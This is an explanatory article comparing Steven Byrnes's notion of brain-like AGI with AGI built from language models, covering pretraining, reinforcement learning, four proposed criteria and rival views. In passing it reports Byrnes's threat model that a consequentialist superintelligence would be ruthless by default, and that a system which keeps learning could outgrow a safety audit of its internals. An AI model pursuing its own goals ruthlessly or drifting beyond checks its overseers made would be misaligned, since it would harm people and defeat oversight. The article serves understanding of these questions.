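# What separates brain-like AGI from AGI based on language models, and whether the distinction holds

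## The two kinds of system and the four proposed criteria

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can do essentially all the intellectual work humans can do. Researchers disagree about what kind of program will achieve it. One candidate, language-model-based AGI, would be developed from the systems behind today's chatbots and coding agents, which are large neural networks that engineers train to predict human-made text, then train further and connect to tools. The other, brain-like AGI, would learn and make decisions by principles similar to the human brain's, whether its designers copied those principles from neuroscience or discovered them independently.

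Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher at the Astera Institute, thinks brain-like AGI and AGI based on language models are different classes of algorithm. Other researchers think language models already have the brain's main features, or are acquiring them one at a time. The dispute is hard to follow without knowing how engineers build a language model and what reinforcement learning is.

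### How engineers build a language model

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic operations whose result depends on adjustable numbers called weights. Large language models have billions of weights or more. Nearly all of these models use a design called the transformer, in which the calculation at each position in a text can draw on earlier positions. The weights start out random, so the network's output is noise at first.

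Next, in pretraining, the training program feeds the network passages from an enormous collection of web pages, books and computer code, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words). At each position the network assigns a probability to every token that might come next, and the program computes a penalty of −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. If the passage is "The capital of France is Paris" and the network gave "Paris" a probability of 0.01, the penalty is about 4.6; at a probability of 0.9 it is about 0.1. The program works out how a small change in each weight would alter the penalty, adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it, and moves on to more text. Byrnes puts the amount of data at tens of thousands of human lifetimes' worth. Predicting the next line of a proof or a quarrel takes more than grammar, so the network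 also learns a good deal about proofs and quarrels.

After pretraining, a network continues documents but does not reliably answer questions or carry out tasks. Developers change that in post-training, which covers everything they do to the weights after pretraining. They usually begin by training the network to reproduce chosen examples of good answers token by token. This is imitation learning, in which a network learns to output what a demonstrator would output in the same situation. Pretraining is also imitation learning, with all the collected text as the demonstrator.

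After that, developers apply reinforcement learning. Suppose the model writes eight solutions to a programming problem and two of them pass a set of automatic tests. The training program adjusts the weights to make the token sequences in the two passing solutions more probable and those in the six failures less probable. Developers need a way to recognise a correct solution, but they don't have to supply one. When a program does the checking, as here, researchers call the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. For tasks with no such check, developers often use scores from people, or from a second network trained to predict people's scores.

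The weights mostly stay fixed while the model is in use. The context window is the text the model can take into account at one time, including the user's request, any documents, and the model's own output so far. Each run of the network from input to output, called a forward pass, produces one token. The surrounding software adds that token to the context and runs the network again. Developers get much better results from this loop by having the model write intermediate text, called a chain of thought, before its answer. This text stays in the context and influences later tokens. Developers also let the model call tools by writing a search query or code, which the software runs before adding the result to the context.

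A model can change its behaviour considerably in this way without any change to its weights, which is called in-context learning. For example, if someone defines an invented word at the start of a conversation, the model will use it correctly a page later. The next conversation starts without the word, unless the software has saved a note and loads it again or the developer later trains on the exchange. The weights are only "mostly" fixed because developers release updated versions and some researchers are trying to update weights during use.

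### Reinforcement learning in a small maze

Reinforcement learning is learning to act in ways that obtain more of a numerical reward. The idea is older than computing. *Goal-Driven Cognition in the Brain* (2014), drawing on the psychologist Edward Thorndike's law of effect, describes how actions that lead to reward become more frequent in similar situations, while actions that lead to little reward or to punishment become less frequent.

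Suppose a simulated mouse is in a maze with one junction. An alcove on the left has water, and an alcove on the right has cheese. The mouse is thirsty. The programmer has written a *reward function*, the rule that assigns reward: 1 point for drinking when thirsty, 1 point for eating when hungry, and 0 for anything else.

The mouse also needs some way to tell that turning left at the junction was a good move, although the turn itself earns nothing. For this it learns a *value function*, an estimate of the future reward to be expected from each place. One standard rule for learning it is

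V(here) ← V(here) + α [ r + γ V(next) − V(here) ]

where r is the reward just received, γ (say 0.9) makes later reward count for slightly less than immediate reward, and α (say 0.5) sets how far each experience moves the estimate. All values start at 0. On the first trip to the left the mouse drinks, and the value of the water alcove goes from 0 to 0.5. The junction stays at 0, since the mouse left it before anything good had happened. On the second trip the step from the junction leads to a place already worth 0.5, so the junction rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.225, and the alcove rises to 0.75. If the mouse goes on turning left, the alcove approaches 1 and the junction 0.9. The estimate of reward has crept backwards from the water to the decision that led to it. The quantity in square brackets, the gap between what the mouse got and what it expected, also has a place in neuroscience, where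 many researchers interpret bursts of dopamine as a signal of roughly this kind.

Reward differs from value in that the programmer sets the reward function in advance, while the system learns the value function from experience and can get it wrong.

If the mouse is now hungry instead of thirsty, and all it has is a table of values learned while thirsty, it will turn left. It will need a number of unrewarded trips, and some lucky wandering to the right, before the table is corrected. This is *model-free* reinforcement learning. But if the mouse has also learned what lies where, including the cheese it passed while thirsty, it can predict that right leads to cheese, apply the reward function to that outcome, and turn right on its first hungry trip. The part of a system that predicts what will happen, including what would follow from actions not yet taken, is its *world model*. Reinforcement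 learning that uses a world model to choose actions is *model-based*. *Goal-Driven Cognition in the Brain* likewise defines the model-based approach as one in which the agent predicts the outcomes of a sequence of actions and uses those predictions to choose.

Real systems replace the table with neural networks, and many divide the work between an "actor", which proposes actions, and a "critic", which estimates value. The vocabulary also fits the post-training of language models, where the situation is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the reward is the result of the test. One disputed point is whether such a model also contains a world model and a value function in any serious sense.

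### Where the term "brain-like AGI" comes from

Byrnes gave the term its present meaning in a blog series called "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety". He published the first of fifteen planned posts in January 2022, continued weekly (*Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety series halfway point*, 2022), and finished that May. In *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety series just finished* (2022), he wrote that brain-like AGI would differ from any known algorithm. For safety purposes, though, he expected it to resemble a model-based reinforcement learner with an actor and a critic, whose value function tracks several quantities at once.

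Byrnes has since rewritten much of the series, and he describes the changes in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*. The third post, *Two subsystems*, is marked as revised in January 2026. He has continued to edit individual posts since then, including the first one in June 2026.

The term "brain-like AGI" draws on an account that divides the brain into two subsystems. In *Two subsystems*, Byrnes assigns more than 90 percent of the brain, including the cortex, striatum and cerebellum, to a Learning Subsystem, which starts with nothing useful in it and learns from experience. The rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is the Steering Subsystem, which evolution has largely wired in advance and which supplies reflexes and reward. *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, a sympathetic essay in the magazine Asterisk, compares the Learning Subsystem to an artificial network that starts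 from random weights. In *Big picture of motivation*, the sixth post, Byrnes draws a parallel with reinforcement learning and treats the cortex as more or less the actor and the world model combined.

On this account, the programmers of a brain-like AGI would write the learning algorithm and the reward function, and nearly all the knowledge would come from running the program. A human lifetime corresponds to one training run. In the announcement, Byrnes describes a "reward function slot" in the source code, into which programmers can put whatever they want. He illustrates the reward function's importance with MuZero, a Google DeepMind program that learns a model of a game and plans with it. If its reward is set to zero in all circumstances, he says, it will produce random moves forever.

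In describing brain-like AGI, Byrnes cares about what a system learns from and what it learns to do, and much less about its circuitry. Brain-like AGI doesn't require chips that imitate the electrical spikes of neurons. It also differs from brain emulation, which copies a particular person's brain neuron by neuron. Byrnes compares the approach to that of the Wright brothers, who studied soaring birds closely but did not copy their flapping.

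Such a system would not need a human personality either. The same learning algorithm with a different reward function would produce a system with different motives, and Byrnes expects those motives to be radically unlike ours. He also doesn't see embodiment as an obstacle, since programmers can supply a virtual body or a robot if intelligence turns out to need one.

In the announcement, Byrnes says that brain-like algorithms are by definition capable of every intelligent behaviour that humans and human societies are capable of. The term "brain-like AGI" therefore already implies that such a system could reach human level, whereas whether language models could is an empirical question. Byrnes also sets a higher bar for AGI than many people do. He doesn't draw an exact line, but his example is a system that writes a business plan, founds the company and builds it up over years to $1 billion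 in annual revenue with no human intervention. In the revised series, he judged language models to be wildly short of that.

### Three meanings of "brain-like"

People who argue about whether language models are brain-like often mean different things by "brain-like". They may mean that a system has abilities similar to a person's, that it uses a learning algorithm similar to the brain's, or that it has developed similar internal representations.

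A system can be humanlike in one of these three ways without being humanlike in the others. A strong chess program plays at or above grandmaster level but examines far more positions than any grandmaster could. A newborn baby has the human learning algorithm but almost none of an adult's abilities. Researchers test for similar representations by recording brain activity while people read, giving the same text to a language model, and measuring how well the numbers inside the network predict the recordings. A good match can arise even if the two learn by quite different rules, because both have learned about the same language and the same world. Conversely, two people who grew up speaking unrelated languages presumably share a learning algorithm, but much of what they have learned differs.

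Early in 2026, an interviewer suggested to Byrnes that existing AI was already powerful and surprisingly brain-like. Byrnes replied that what an AI can do is a separate question from which algorithms created it, how they work and where they get their capabilities. He classifies systems by their algorithms, so passing for a human expert doesn't make a language model brain-like in his sense, and even a clumsy program could qualify. Abilities still count as evidence, because a particular algorithm may be the only practical way to get a particular ability, but someone has to argue for that link in each case.

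### The four criteria

Four features run through Byrnes's account of what makes an algorithm brain-like:

1. **Learning from scratch.** The parts of the system that hold its knowledge and skills start with contents useless for behaviour, such as random weights or an empty memory, and become useful only through learning.
2. **Lifelong learning**, which AI researchers usually call continual learning. The system goes on acquiring lasting knowledge and skills for as long as it operates, and later learning builds on earlier learning.
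3. **Model-based reinforcement learning.** The system learns to predict its environment and uses the predictions to choose actions that it expects to bring reward.
4. **A built-in reward function.** A rule that comes from outside the learning process, from evolution in animals and from programmers in machines, determines what counts as reward.

Byrnes grants that some of his assumptions about brain-like AGI also hold for some existing algorithms, but he thinks nobody has yet invented the whole architecture, with all its parts and the way they connect. A critic can therefore challenge the distinction by showing that language models already meet one of the four criteria, or by arguing that they could come to meet all four and still be language models.

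### Why the classification matters

Some people use the distinction to forecast when AGI will arrive. If AGI needs an ingredient that language models lack and cannot easily acquire, then rapid progress in language models is weak evidence that AGI is near. The most publicly debated ingredient is lifelong learning. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, a news article, describes the opposing views going into 2026. The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel had called the absence of lifelong learning a "huge huge problem" that would not be solved in the next few years, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said that his company had some evidence that the problem was easier than it seems, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution within 2026. In the announcement of his revised series, Byrnes forecasts superintelligent brain-like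 AGI in 5 to 25 years, but adds that it might take more or less time.

The other use concerns safety, where the answer matters more. Developers have been fairly successful at getting language models to follow instructions in a common-sense way. If AGI will be a language model, or something of the same class, that record, good and bad, is direct evidence about AGI. Byrnes thinks it is not, mainly because he attributes language models' abilities to imitation. He writes of language models and reinforcement-learning agents that "You can't extrapolate from one to the other".

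The criteria matter individually as well as together. Suppose a laboratory spends three months studying a model's internals and concludes that it has no dangerous aims. If the weights are fixed, that conclusion still describes the same network at the end of the year, but a system that keeps learning while it runs will have changed. Byrnes asks whether anyone would keep pausing such a system to re-examine it while less careful competitors let theirs run. Byrnes also wants a research field devoted to designing reward functions that would give an AGI some concern for human welfare. The value of that work depends on whether the AGI that people build gets its motives from a reward function.

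## The case that they are different classes of algorithm

Byrnes begins by asking how a system can do anything competently. An AI that founds a company has picked a long series of useful actions from a vastly larger number of useless ones, which it can't have done by luck. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, a February 2026 post about artificial superintelligence (ASI, meaning AI far more capable than people), he claims that only two explanations work in practice. The first, which he calls consequentialism, is that the system has something like desires about the future and searches for actions that will fulfil them. The second is imitation, in which the system has learned to predict what a skilled human would do and does that. Byrnes thinks brains rely on consequentialism and language models rely almost entirely on imitation.

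### How a brain decides, on Byrnes's account

Suppose a woman at her desk thinks, "I'll go to the gym." Byrnes describes this thought as a pattern of activity across much of her cortex, which he calls the Thought Generator. Her cortex has learned to predict what she will see, hear and feel, and those predictions limit what she can think. For example, she can't think she is looking at a cat on her desk when the desk is plainly empty. She can still think many things within those limits, and reinforcement learning has made some more likely than others.

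A set of learned circuits in and around the striatum then scores the thought. Byrnes calls these circuits Thought Assessors and supposes there are hundreds or thousands of them. Each has learned to predict one signal from the Steering Subsystem, the mostly innate part of the brain. One might predict a sweet taste and another might predict tears. A particularly important one predicts whether the thought is good overall. The assessors respond to the thought itself, so thinking about eating candy is enough for one to predict sweetness.

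Genes can't wire up a reaction to "going to the gym", because each brain learns the concept from scratch and stores it in a different place in the cortex. The scores solve this problem by giving genes a short, standard list to wire reactions to. The hypothalamus and brainstem combine the scores with their own information about pain, hunger and so on to produce an overall evaluation, which Byrnes calls valence. If the valence is high, the thought persists, starts to control her muscles and leads to further thoughts. If it is low, the cortex replaces the thought with another, such as "What if I went to the café instead?" Signals from the Steering Subsystem also train the assessors and the cortex, so over a lifetime the assessors predict more accurately and the cortex produces thoughts with higher valence.

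The Steering Subsystem usually uses the assessors' estimate of how good a thought is, but it can override it. Rats that have learned to avoid a cue for unpleasantly salty water will approach the same cue once they are short of salt. In Byrnes's interpretation, the learned estimate still marks the cue as bad, but another assessor predicts a taste of salt, and the Steering Subsystem's innate circuits give that prediction priority because the body needs salt.

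Byrnes calls all this model-based reinforcement learning, but only in the minimal sense that people predict, learn from reward, and use both abilities together when they decide what to do. He thinks the brain differs from textbook versions of the method, in which reward depends only on the situation and the action, because reward in the brain also depends on what the animal is thinking. He presents the model as his current belief, not a consensus among neuroscientists. Parts of it have experimental support. For example, Johnson and Redish (2007) recorded from the hippocampus of rats at a fork in a maze and found signs that the animals imagined one route and then the other.

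### A map of possible algorithms

In a talk based on his series, Byrnes drew a map of all the algorithms that might lead to AGI. He put foundation models, the large pretrained networks that include language models, in the top left corner. In the bottom left he put a simulation of animal evolution, which could work in theory but might take an absurd amount of computing. He placed his own work in the bottom right, with model-based reinforcement learning. That corner also contains DeepMind's MuZero, the human brain, and H-JEPA, AI researcher Yann LeCun's design for a system that plans using predictions of the future at several levels of abstraction.

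Byrnes claims that model-based reinforcement learning algorithms, including the brain's, get their competence in the same general way, and that for safety purposes brain-like AGI has more in common with MuZero than with a language model. He doesn't claim that the brain works like MuZero in detail. He guesses that researchers have published some 500 kinds of model-based reinforcement learning, all different from one another and from the brain.

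Byrnes also gave a reason to expect AGI from the brain's corner of the map. Some tasks have more or less one best algorithm. People have more than once independently invented the fast Fourier transform, the standard way to break a large signal into its frequencies, and he would expect aliens to use some version of it too. Perhaps brains have likewise found the one best algorithm for working things out and getting things done. He said this was not a strong argument. The map's axes also don't measure anything, so the distance between its corners depends on the contrast between imitation and reinforcement.

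### Imitation and reinforcement

Byrnes states the contrast most fully in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), where he considers why an AI would output "blah", as part of a skilful plan, instead of something else. For a current language model, he says, 99 percent of the explanation is that humans would output "blah" in similar circumstances. For a brain-like AGI, he says, 99 percent of it is that "blah" belongs to a plan the AI wants to carry out, and it wants this because of its present and past rewards.

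If the next letter in a training passage is "a", a language model learns to predict "a" there, and when people use the model, the software takes its prediction as the output. The model therefore tends to write what people wrote in its training text. Byrnes calls this "the magical transmutation of observations into behavior". Engineers understand the process, but he calls it magical because he thinks nothing in biology works that way.

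A language model can output its predictions directly, because the predicted token and the output token are the same thing. A brain couldn't do this, he argues, because its predictions and its actions come in different forms. When someone listens to a friend, their brain predicts sounds. When they speak, their brain sends commands to the larynx and tongue, and no simple rule converts the predicted sounds into those commands.

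People copy each other, but Byrnes thinks they do so because they want to, consciously or not, and that this desire ultimately comes from reward. You become more likely to try skateboarding if someone you admire takes it up, and less likely if someone you despise does. A network that has only been pretrained has no such preference and will continue either person's writing equally fluently. Byrnes also imagines someone with no social instincts who sees a man stand in a queue and come away with ice cream. The observer learns that queueing is possible and leads to ice cream, but he won't join the queue unless he already likes ice cream.

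Byrnes also gives an example from language. Children who grow up without a grammatical language can create one together, as deaf children in Nicaragua did with Nicaraguan Sign Language. A language model trained on data with no grammatical language in it would never start to produce any. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since the children had one another and plenty they wanted to say. A fairer test would put many networks in a shared environment and reward them for communicating, but that would be reinforcement learning, so Byrnes's contrast would still hold.

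Byrnes illustrates the figure of 99 percent with an example he calls somewhat made-up, in which someone asks a model for a difficult proof. With random weights, the model's chance of answering correctly is 1 in 10⁵⁰. The chance rises to 0.1 percent after pretraining, 1 percent after training on human or AI feedback, and 30 percent after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Measured in powers of ten, pretraining supplies 47 of the roughly 49.5 steps, or 95 percent of the improvement. However, this way of counting heavily favours pretraining, because it gives credit for learning that proofs consist of words at all. A longer proof would also have a smaller starting probability, so pretraining's share would approach 100 percent almost regardless of the later training. A mathematician using the model would care much more about the rise from 0.1 to 30 percent.

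Byrnes also argues that post-training mostly makes some of the patterns from pretraining more likely than others, rather than building new ones. Training on feedback uses far less computing than pretraining, and developers often add a penalty that keeps the weights from drifting far. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses more than that, but he thinks most of it goes on generating attempted answers and relatively little on changing weights. He cites three papers from 2025 that play down what reinforcement learning adds, but says his view might stop being true if developers scale it up far enough. A commenter on the February 2026 post replied that reinforcement learning's growing share of training should already have made him less certain.

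The same commenter raised a harder objection, that since humans invent things, a perfect imitator of humans would invent things too. Byrnes replied that he accepts that language models capture deep knowledge. He claims that a model can imitate "Joe today" and Joe after a month of studying category theory (an abstract branch of mathematics), but can't imitate the change from one to the other in a way that would carry over to a subject missing from its training data. In *You can’t imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026), he attributes this to fixed weights, because he thinks real understanding has to be in the weights and not in the context window.

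Byrnes illustrates the point by imagining millions of language models sealed in a box with a virtual world to explore for the equivalent of thousands of years. Humans went through something similar, and they invented farming, mathematics and industry without any outside source of training data. Byrnes predicts that today's kind of language model would produce nothing comparable. He thinks they could match human progress only if their designers added a process for choosing which new ideas to keep, based on whether the ideas achieved anything. Over the centuries, the influence of the original human text would then fade. Nobody can run this experiment, so it explains Byrnes's view but provides little evidence for it.

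### The cortex as an existence proof

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes argues that AI researchers have yet to discover a "simple(ish) core of intelligence", and that the human cortex proves it exists. He describes the cortex as a more or less uniform learning algorithm that starts from random settings and consists of about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers. Neuroscientists have dozens of contradictory theories about what the layers do. If one of them were correct and complete, he says, somebody could turn it into a program that sees, talks, reasons and runs companies. Since no existing simulation comes close to this, he concludes that at least one very powerful learning algorithm remains undiscovered.

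Byrnes has a version of the argument that doesn't assume the cortex is uniform or that it learns from scratch, since both claims are disputed. Whatever the brain's algorithm is, it has to be specified in the genome, which is fairly small. Evolution had little time to change it after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Yet humans used this one algorithm, without modification, to invent computers and rockets, which have no obvious connection to survival on the African savannah.

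Byrnes argues that such an algorithm could exist even though nobody has found it, despite the money at stake, because an idea can be simple in hindsight and still very hard to find. He concedes that sudden breakthroughs in potentially lucrative technologies are rare. But people took a surprisingly long time to put wheels on suitcases, and the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, remains unproven despite a long-standing million-dollar prize.

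The argument is convincing that brains are one route to AGI and that nobody knows how to build one. But it doesn't show whether other routes exist, so Byrnes needs a separate argument that language models won't reach AGI. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he says he believes they won't, but that he won't argue for it there.

Byrnes's demanding test for AGI, that it could found and build up a company with no human help, helps explain his confidence. If people were like current AIs, he says, they could do bits of that work, but angels would have to keep stepping in to assign tasks and hold the project together. Similarly, he thinks nobody will need to develop good algorithms for controlling robots, because an AGI would pick up the controls and learn, as a person can learn to operate an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot within a few hours. Economists tend to assume that humans will have to develop these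 algorithms, and many AI researchers expect future AIs to do it.

Byrnes compares the development of such a system to that of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, without studying human games. Getting a program like that to the level of a skilled human takes a lot of work, but getting it far beyond that level takes very little more. He thinks language models gain impressive abilities quickly through imitation but have no clear way to keep improving beyond existing human knowledge. Brain-like AGI would have to do the harder work of reaching human understanding without relying on imitation, and he sees no reason why the methods that got it there would stop working at that point.

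The analogy with AlphaZero has a weakness, because board games are unusually well suited to this kind of learning. The rules are exact, a program can easily play millions of games, and the winner is always clear. Running a company or founding a science has none of these advantages. Byrnes can reply that humans learned to do both anyway, but his argument then rests on the human cortex, with AlphaZero only as an illustration.

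### Predictions that would tell the classes apart

Byrnes guesses that human-level AGI running at human speed will need roughly one consumer gaming GPU, both to train it from scratch and to run it. He puts the computing at a thousandth of what developers used to train language models in 2022, and thinks training from random settings to adult level might take a couple of weeks. By contrast, most people expect AGI based on language models to take enormous data centres and a great deal of engineering. Byrnes bases his estimate on his views about what the brain computes, and does not defend it in *Foom & Doom 1*.

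He also guesses that once the new approach is doing anything that looks like a step towards AGI, getting from there to superintelligence will take "maybe 0–30 person-years of R&D", a figure he introduces with "I dunno". He says that in AI 2027, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress, crossing the same gap takes millions of person-years. He expects it to take two years at most, and he doesn't rule out a single training run that goes the whole way.

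Byrnes bases his low figure for research effort mainly on his belief that intelligence has a simple core, and partly on the comparison with AlphaZero. Without imitation, a system has to learn language and do useful intellectual work on its own before anyone takes notice, and Byrnes thinks that is most of the difficulty. After that, its developers could give it more neurons, run it faster or make copies that share what they learn. An objection in the style of Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher known for predicting gradual progress, is that developers would use these advantages earlier to make up for a weaker algorithm, so progress would be smooth. Byrnes replies that smooth progress requires some obstacle that is slow to remove, and he can't think of one. This is weak support, since nobody has the design yet and its obstacles are hard to foresee. In July 2026 he added a note about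 language models' long record of gradual improvement in their algorithms. He thinks people overstate that record, and that the true part comes from language models' reliance on data and computing, so it wouldn't apply to brain-like AGI.

Byrnes will have been wrong if large companies reach AGI with ever larger clusters and years of steady engineering. His guesses are much harder to check in advance, because he also predicts that brain-like AI will look obscure and unimpressive until shortly before it overtakes everything else. A lack of visible progress on brain-like AI is therefore not evidence for or against his view.

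### What Byrnes conceded in 2026

Byrnes now says that language models will never match a human brain in certain respects. He used to say that they would plateau, but he withdrew the word in a February 2026 interview because it implies that they will stop improving in every respect. He gave the example of chess programs, which haven't plateaued because they keep getting better at chess.

The interviewer, a software engineer who had largely stopped reading his own code, asked Byrnes whether the new coding agents had surprised him. Byrnes said he had never held a strong view on how far they would get, but he supposed they could do more than he would have guessed. He had not yet installed one himself. He said he didn't know whether the remaining gaps would close soon or reflected a lasting limit.

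He attributed the success to the models' training. Companies spend billions of dollars a year on specialised training data and practice environments. They have worked especially hard on coding, and the internet is also full of code. Even mathematics olympiad problems, which are supposed to be original, resemble tens of thousands of published ones and can be solved with a limited number of techniques. The interviewer replied that all of mathematics and physics is made of the same few building blocks, so calling a task "similar" to the training data explains very little. That is a fair objection, because if every success turns out afterwards to have been similar enough, similarity can't predict what a model will fail at.

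Byrnes offered one testable case. He guessed that if he spent a year inventing a strange programming language and kept it off the internet, he would be better at using it than Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, though he was not completely sure. His central claim was still that language models couldn't go on for years building new concepts on top of other new concepts, as human societies do.

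### Whether the new kind would be "just" more machine learning

One objection to the distinction is that brain-like AGI, if it comes, will be another variety of machine learning, a field that has already absorbed many new varieties. The blogger Scott Alexander makes a version of this argument in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026). He arranges the history of AI as a family tree, with neural networks in the 1950s, modern deep learning around 2010, the transformer in 2017, chatbots in 2022 and chain-of-thought reasoning in 2024. He then asks how far back a new paradigm for AGI, if one is needed, would share an ancestor with today's language models. It will very likely use neural networks, since the brain is one, and probably deep learning too, so on this view it could be a fairly small branch of the tree.

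Byrnes accepts that brain-like AGI belongs to machine learning, but he objects to calling it "just" machine learning. A frogfish and a human are both animals, he says, yet they differ in nearly every way that matters. Even closely related algorithms can behave differently. "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) found that transformers and LSTMs, an older kind of network for text, improved along different curves as they grew. Byrnes expects the change from language models to brain-like AGI to be much bigger than the change from LSTMs to transformers.

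MuZero is a better reply to Alexander than the frogfish. MuZero and language models are closely related, since both are deep neural networks trained through small adjustments to their weights, but they get their competence from different sources. MuZero never gets past random moves without a reward, as Byrnes notes in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, whereas pretraining a language model involves no reward and still produces fluent writing.

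If systems are sorted by the source of their competence, a system can also move from one class to the other. *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* allows for this. Byrnes writes that either language models will keep depending mainly on imitation and never reach superintelligence, or someone will find a way to make them draw on the full power of consequentialism. He expects a new paradigm to arrive instead, but says the difference hardly matters for his warning, because he thinks the resulting AI would be ruthless by default either way. The difference does matter for the classification, because developers could make language models more consequentialist by gradually adding reinforcement learning, and Byrnes doesn't say at what point the result would become the other kind of system.

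## The case that transformers already belong to the same class

Byrnes's opponents make two different claims. Some hold the identity view, that the cortex and the transformer are already the same kind of thing, a large general-purpose network that learns by predicting its input. Others hold the convergence view. They accept that today's language models lack much of what brains have, but expect developers to add it piece by piece until the distinction no longer matters.

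### The universal learning machine

Jacob Cannell, who founded the computing company Vast, gave the identity view its best-known statement in *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*. He published it on the discussion site LessWrong on 24 June 2015, according to his company's anniversary post, *A Decade Later* (2025). He argued that people learn all their significant mental algorithms, and that genes supply only the machinery for learning and reward, a rough initial layout, and a small library of simple circuits. This was nearly the opposite of the view in evolutionary psychology, which was the source of much of the thinking on LessWrong. Evolutionary psychology treats the mind as a collection of specialised programs that evolved for jobs such as recognising faces or choosing mates.

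Cannell defines a universal learning machine by three components. The first is a prior, which determines what kinds of internal program the machine can learn and which it favours at the start. The second is an initial utility function, which serves as a reward function. The third is a general learning algorithm, which keeps revising the internal program as observations arrive, favouring programs expected to yield more utility. Before it has any experience, such a machine contains a little code for learning and a great deal of noise.

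Cannell's main evidence came from brains with unusual inputs. In an experiment published in 2000, Sharma and colleagues rerouted nerves from ferrets' eyes to the auditory cortex. That tissue developed the edge detectors typical of visual cortex, and the animals could see with it, though less well than normal. Some blind people find their way by clicking their tongues and listening to the echoes, which they process largely in what would otherwise be visual cortex. Cannell concluded that the data a patch of cortex receives determine what it becomes. A commenter objected that specialised regions turn up in the same places in nearly everyone, and that damage to one can cause a specific, lasting disability such as face blindness. Cannell replied that once a brain has loaded software into a piece of hardware, breaking the hardware breaks the software, so the disabilities are equally compatible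 with both theories.

The post predates the transformer. After OpenAI released GPT-4, Cannell wrote that transformer language models were almost exactly the minimal, generic design he had envisioned. He estimated that training GPT-4 took about 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, perhaps slightly more than a human brain performs by adulthood. He considered the arrival of humanlike ability at roughly that scale the best confirmation his theory had received. But he also described GPT-4 as mostly a world model with a bit of a critic, and said it still lacked planning.

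By Cannell's own definition, a pretrained transformer is only part of a universal learning machine, which also needs a utility function and learning that never stops. Those are two of Byrnes's four criteria. Both also describe the brain in similar terms, as a big learner that starts out nearly empty alongside a small innate system for reward. They disagree mainly about the learner. Byrnes thinks nobody has found the cortex's algorithm, while Cannell thinks engineers have found something equivalent and need to build the rest around it.

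Cannell and Byrnes also disagree about what would shape an AGI's character. Cannell writes that data is ultimately all that matters, and that an AGI trained on human data could have a mind within the human range. Byrnes thinks the reward function matters most.

### Millidge's comparison of sizes

Beren Millidge, who has worked in both neuroscience and machine learning, wrote in *Composable latent spaces BCIs modular minds* (2023) that machine-learning models "have basically cracked many of the secrets of the cortex". People arguing with Byrnes have quoted the line as an expert's verdict, but it is a passing remark in a post that also discusses populations of AI agents exchanging code and weights. Millidge briefly explains that the models and the cortex are both very large neural networks with unsupervised learning objectives, meaning that they learn from raw data without labelled answers.

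Millidge had made a more detailed comparison the year before in *The scale of the brain vs machine learning* (2022), treating each synapse as equivalent to one weight. The human cortex has about 16 billion neurons. At a low estimate of 1,000 synapses each, that makes 16 trillion weights, roughly a hundred times as many as GPT-3 had. Millidge attributed language to 3 of the cortex's roughly 50 anatomical areas, or 6 percent, and estimated that they contain 400 to 700 billion weights. Google's PaLM, then among the largest language models, had 540 billion. Six percent of 16 trillion is closer to one trillion, but Millidge expects his figures to be right only to within a factor of ten or a hundred. He thought language models were also at about human level in language, so brains and transformers seemed to get similar results from similar numbers of connections.

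The match is weaker for hearing and vision. By the same method, the auditory cortex has 700 billion to a trillion weights, yet OpenAI's Whisper, with 1.2 billion, transcribed speech almost as well as people. The gap is even larger in vision. Millidge suggests that the artificial systems are more efficient, or that the brain is solving a harder problem, such as interpreting continuous video. Either could be true, but then the close match in language may be a coincidence.

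The amounts of data don't match either. Someone reading 250 words a minute for 80 years without sleeping would read about 10 billion words, and language models in 2022 were already trained on at least ten times that. Millidge thinks the brain probably learns more from each example, partly because people can seek out the experience they need. He adds that a brain learns while it is acting, from one moment at a time, in the order things happen.

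Millidge's full account of the brain is close to Byrnes's. He describes 10 to 15 large networks that learn from scratch, surrounded by a thin layer of fixed circuits that, among other things, adjust the reward function to the body's current needs. He saw no fundamental obstacle to building such a system and thought it would take only some further scaling and a few design details. So his remark about the cortex supports the claim that engineers understand the learning part, but it doesn't imply that a language model is a complete brain-like system.

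Defenders of the identity view also argue against Byrnes's undiscovered algorithm by pointing to alternatives to the transformer. Several of these, including Mamba and RWKV, have performed about as well as transformers but not much better. This suggests that the details of a design matter little once it is good enough, and that most progress comes from scale. However, these alternatives also learn by predicting text, so a limit they share with transformers could come from that training method.

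### The convergence view

Seth Herd spent years in a laboratory that builds detailed models of the cortex. In *Real AGI* (2024), he argues that human cognition comes from several brain systems working together, and that AI will advance in a similar way. He uses "real AGI" to mean a system that reasons, reflects on its own thinking, pursues goals without close direction and keeps learning. He expects developers to build it by putting a language model at the centre of a larger system and adding the missing abilities one by one. He considers each addition easy compared with inventing the language model.

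Continuous learning is the most relevant ability here. Herd distinguishes four kinds in humans and proposes a counterpart in language-model agents for each.

| Kind of learning in humans | Counterpart in an agent |
|---|---|
| Working memory | The context window |
| Episodic memory (memory of particular events) | A searchable store of text from past sessions |
| Gradual learning of facts and habits | Updating the weights on examples from use |
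| Dopamine-based reinforcement learning with a strong critic | Continued reinforcement learning, with feedback from users or from the model itself |

At the time, he judged that agents had "one and a fraction" of the four. He also expected the abilities to strengthen one another, since an agent that can remember the result of a long calculation doesn't have to repeat it.

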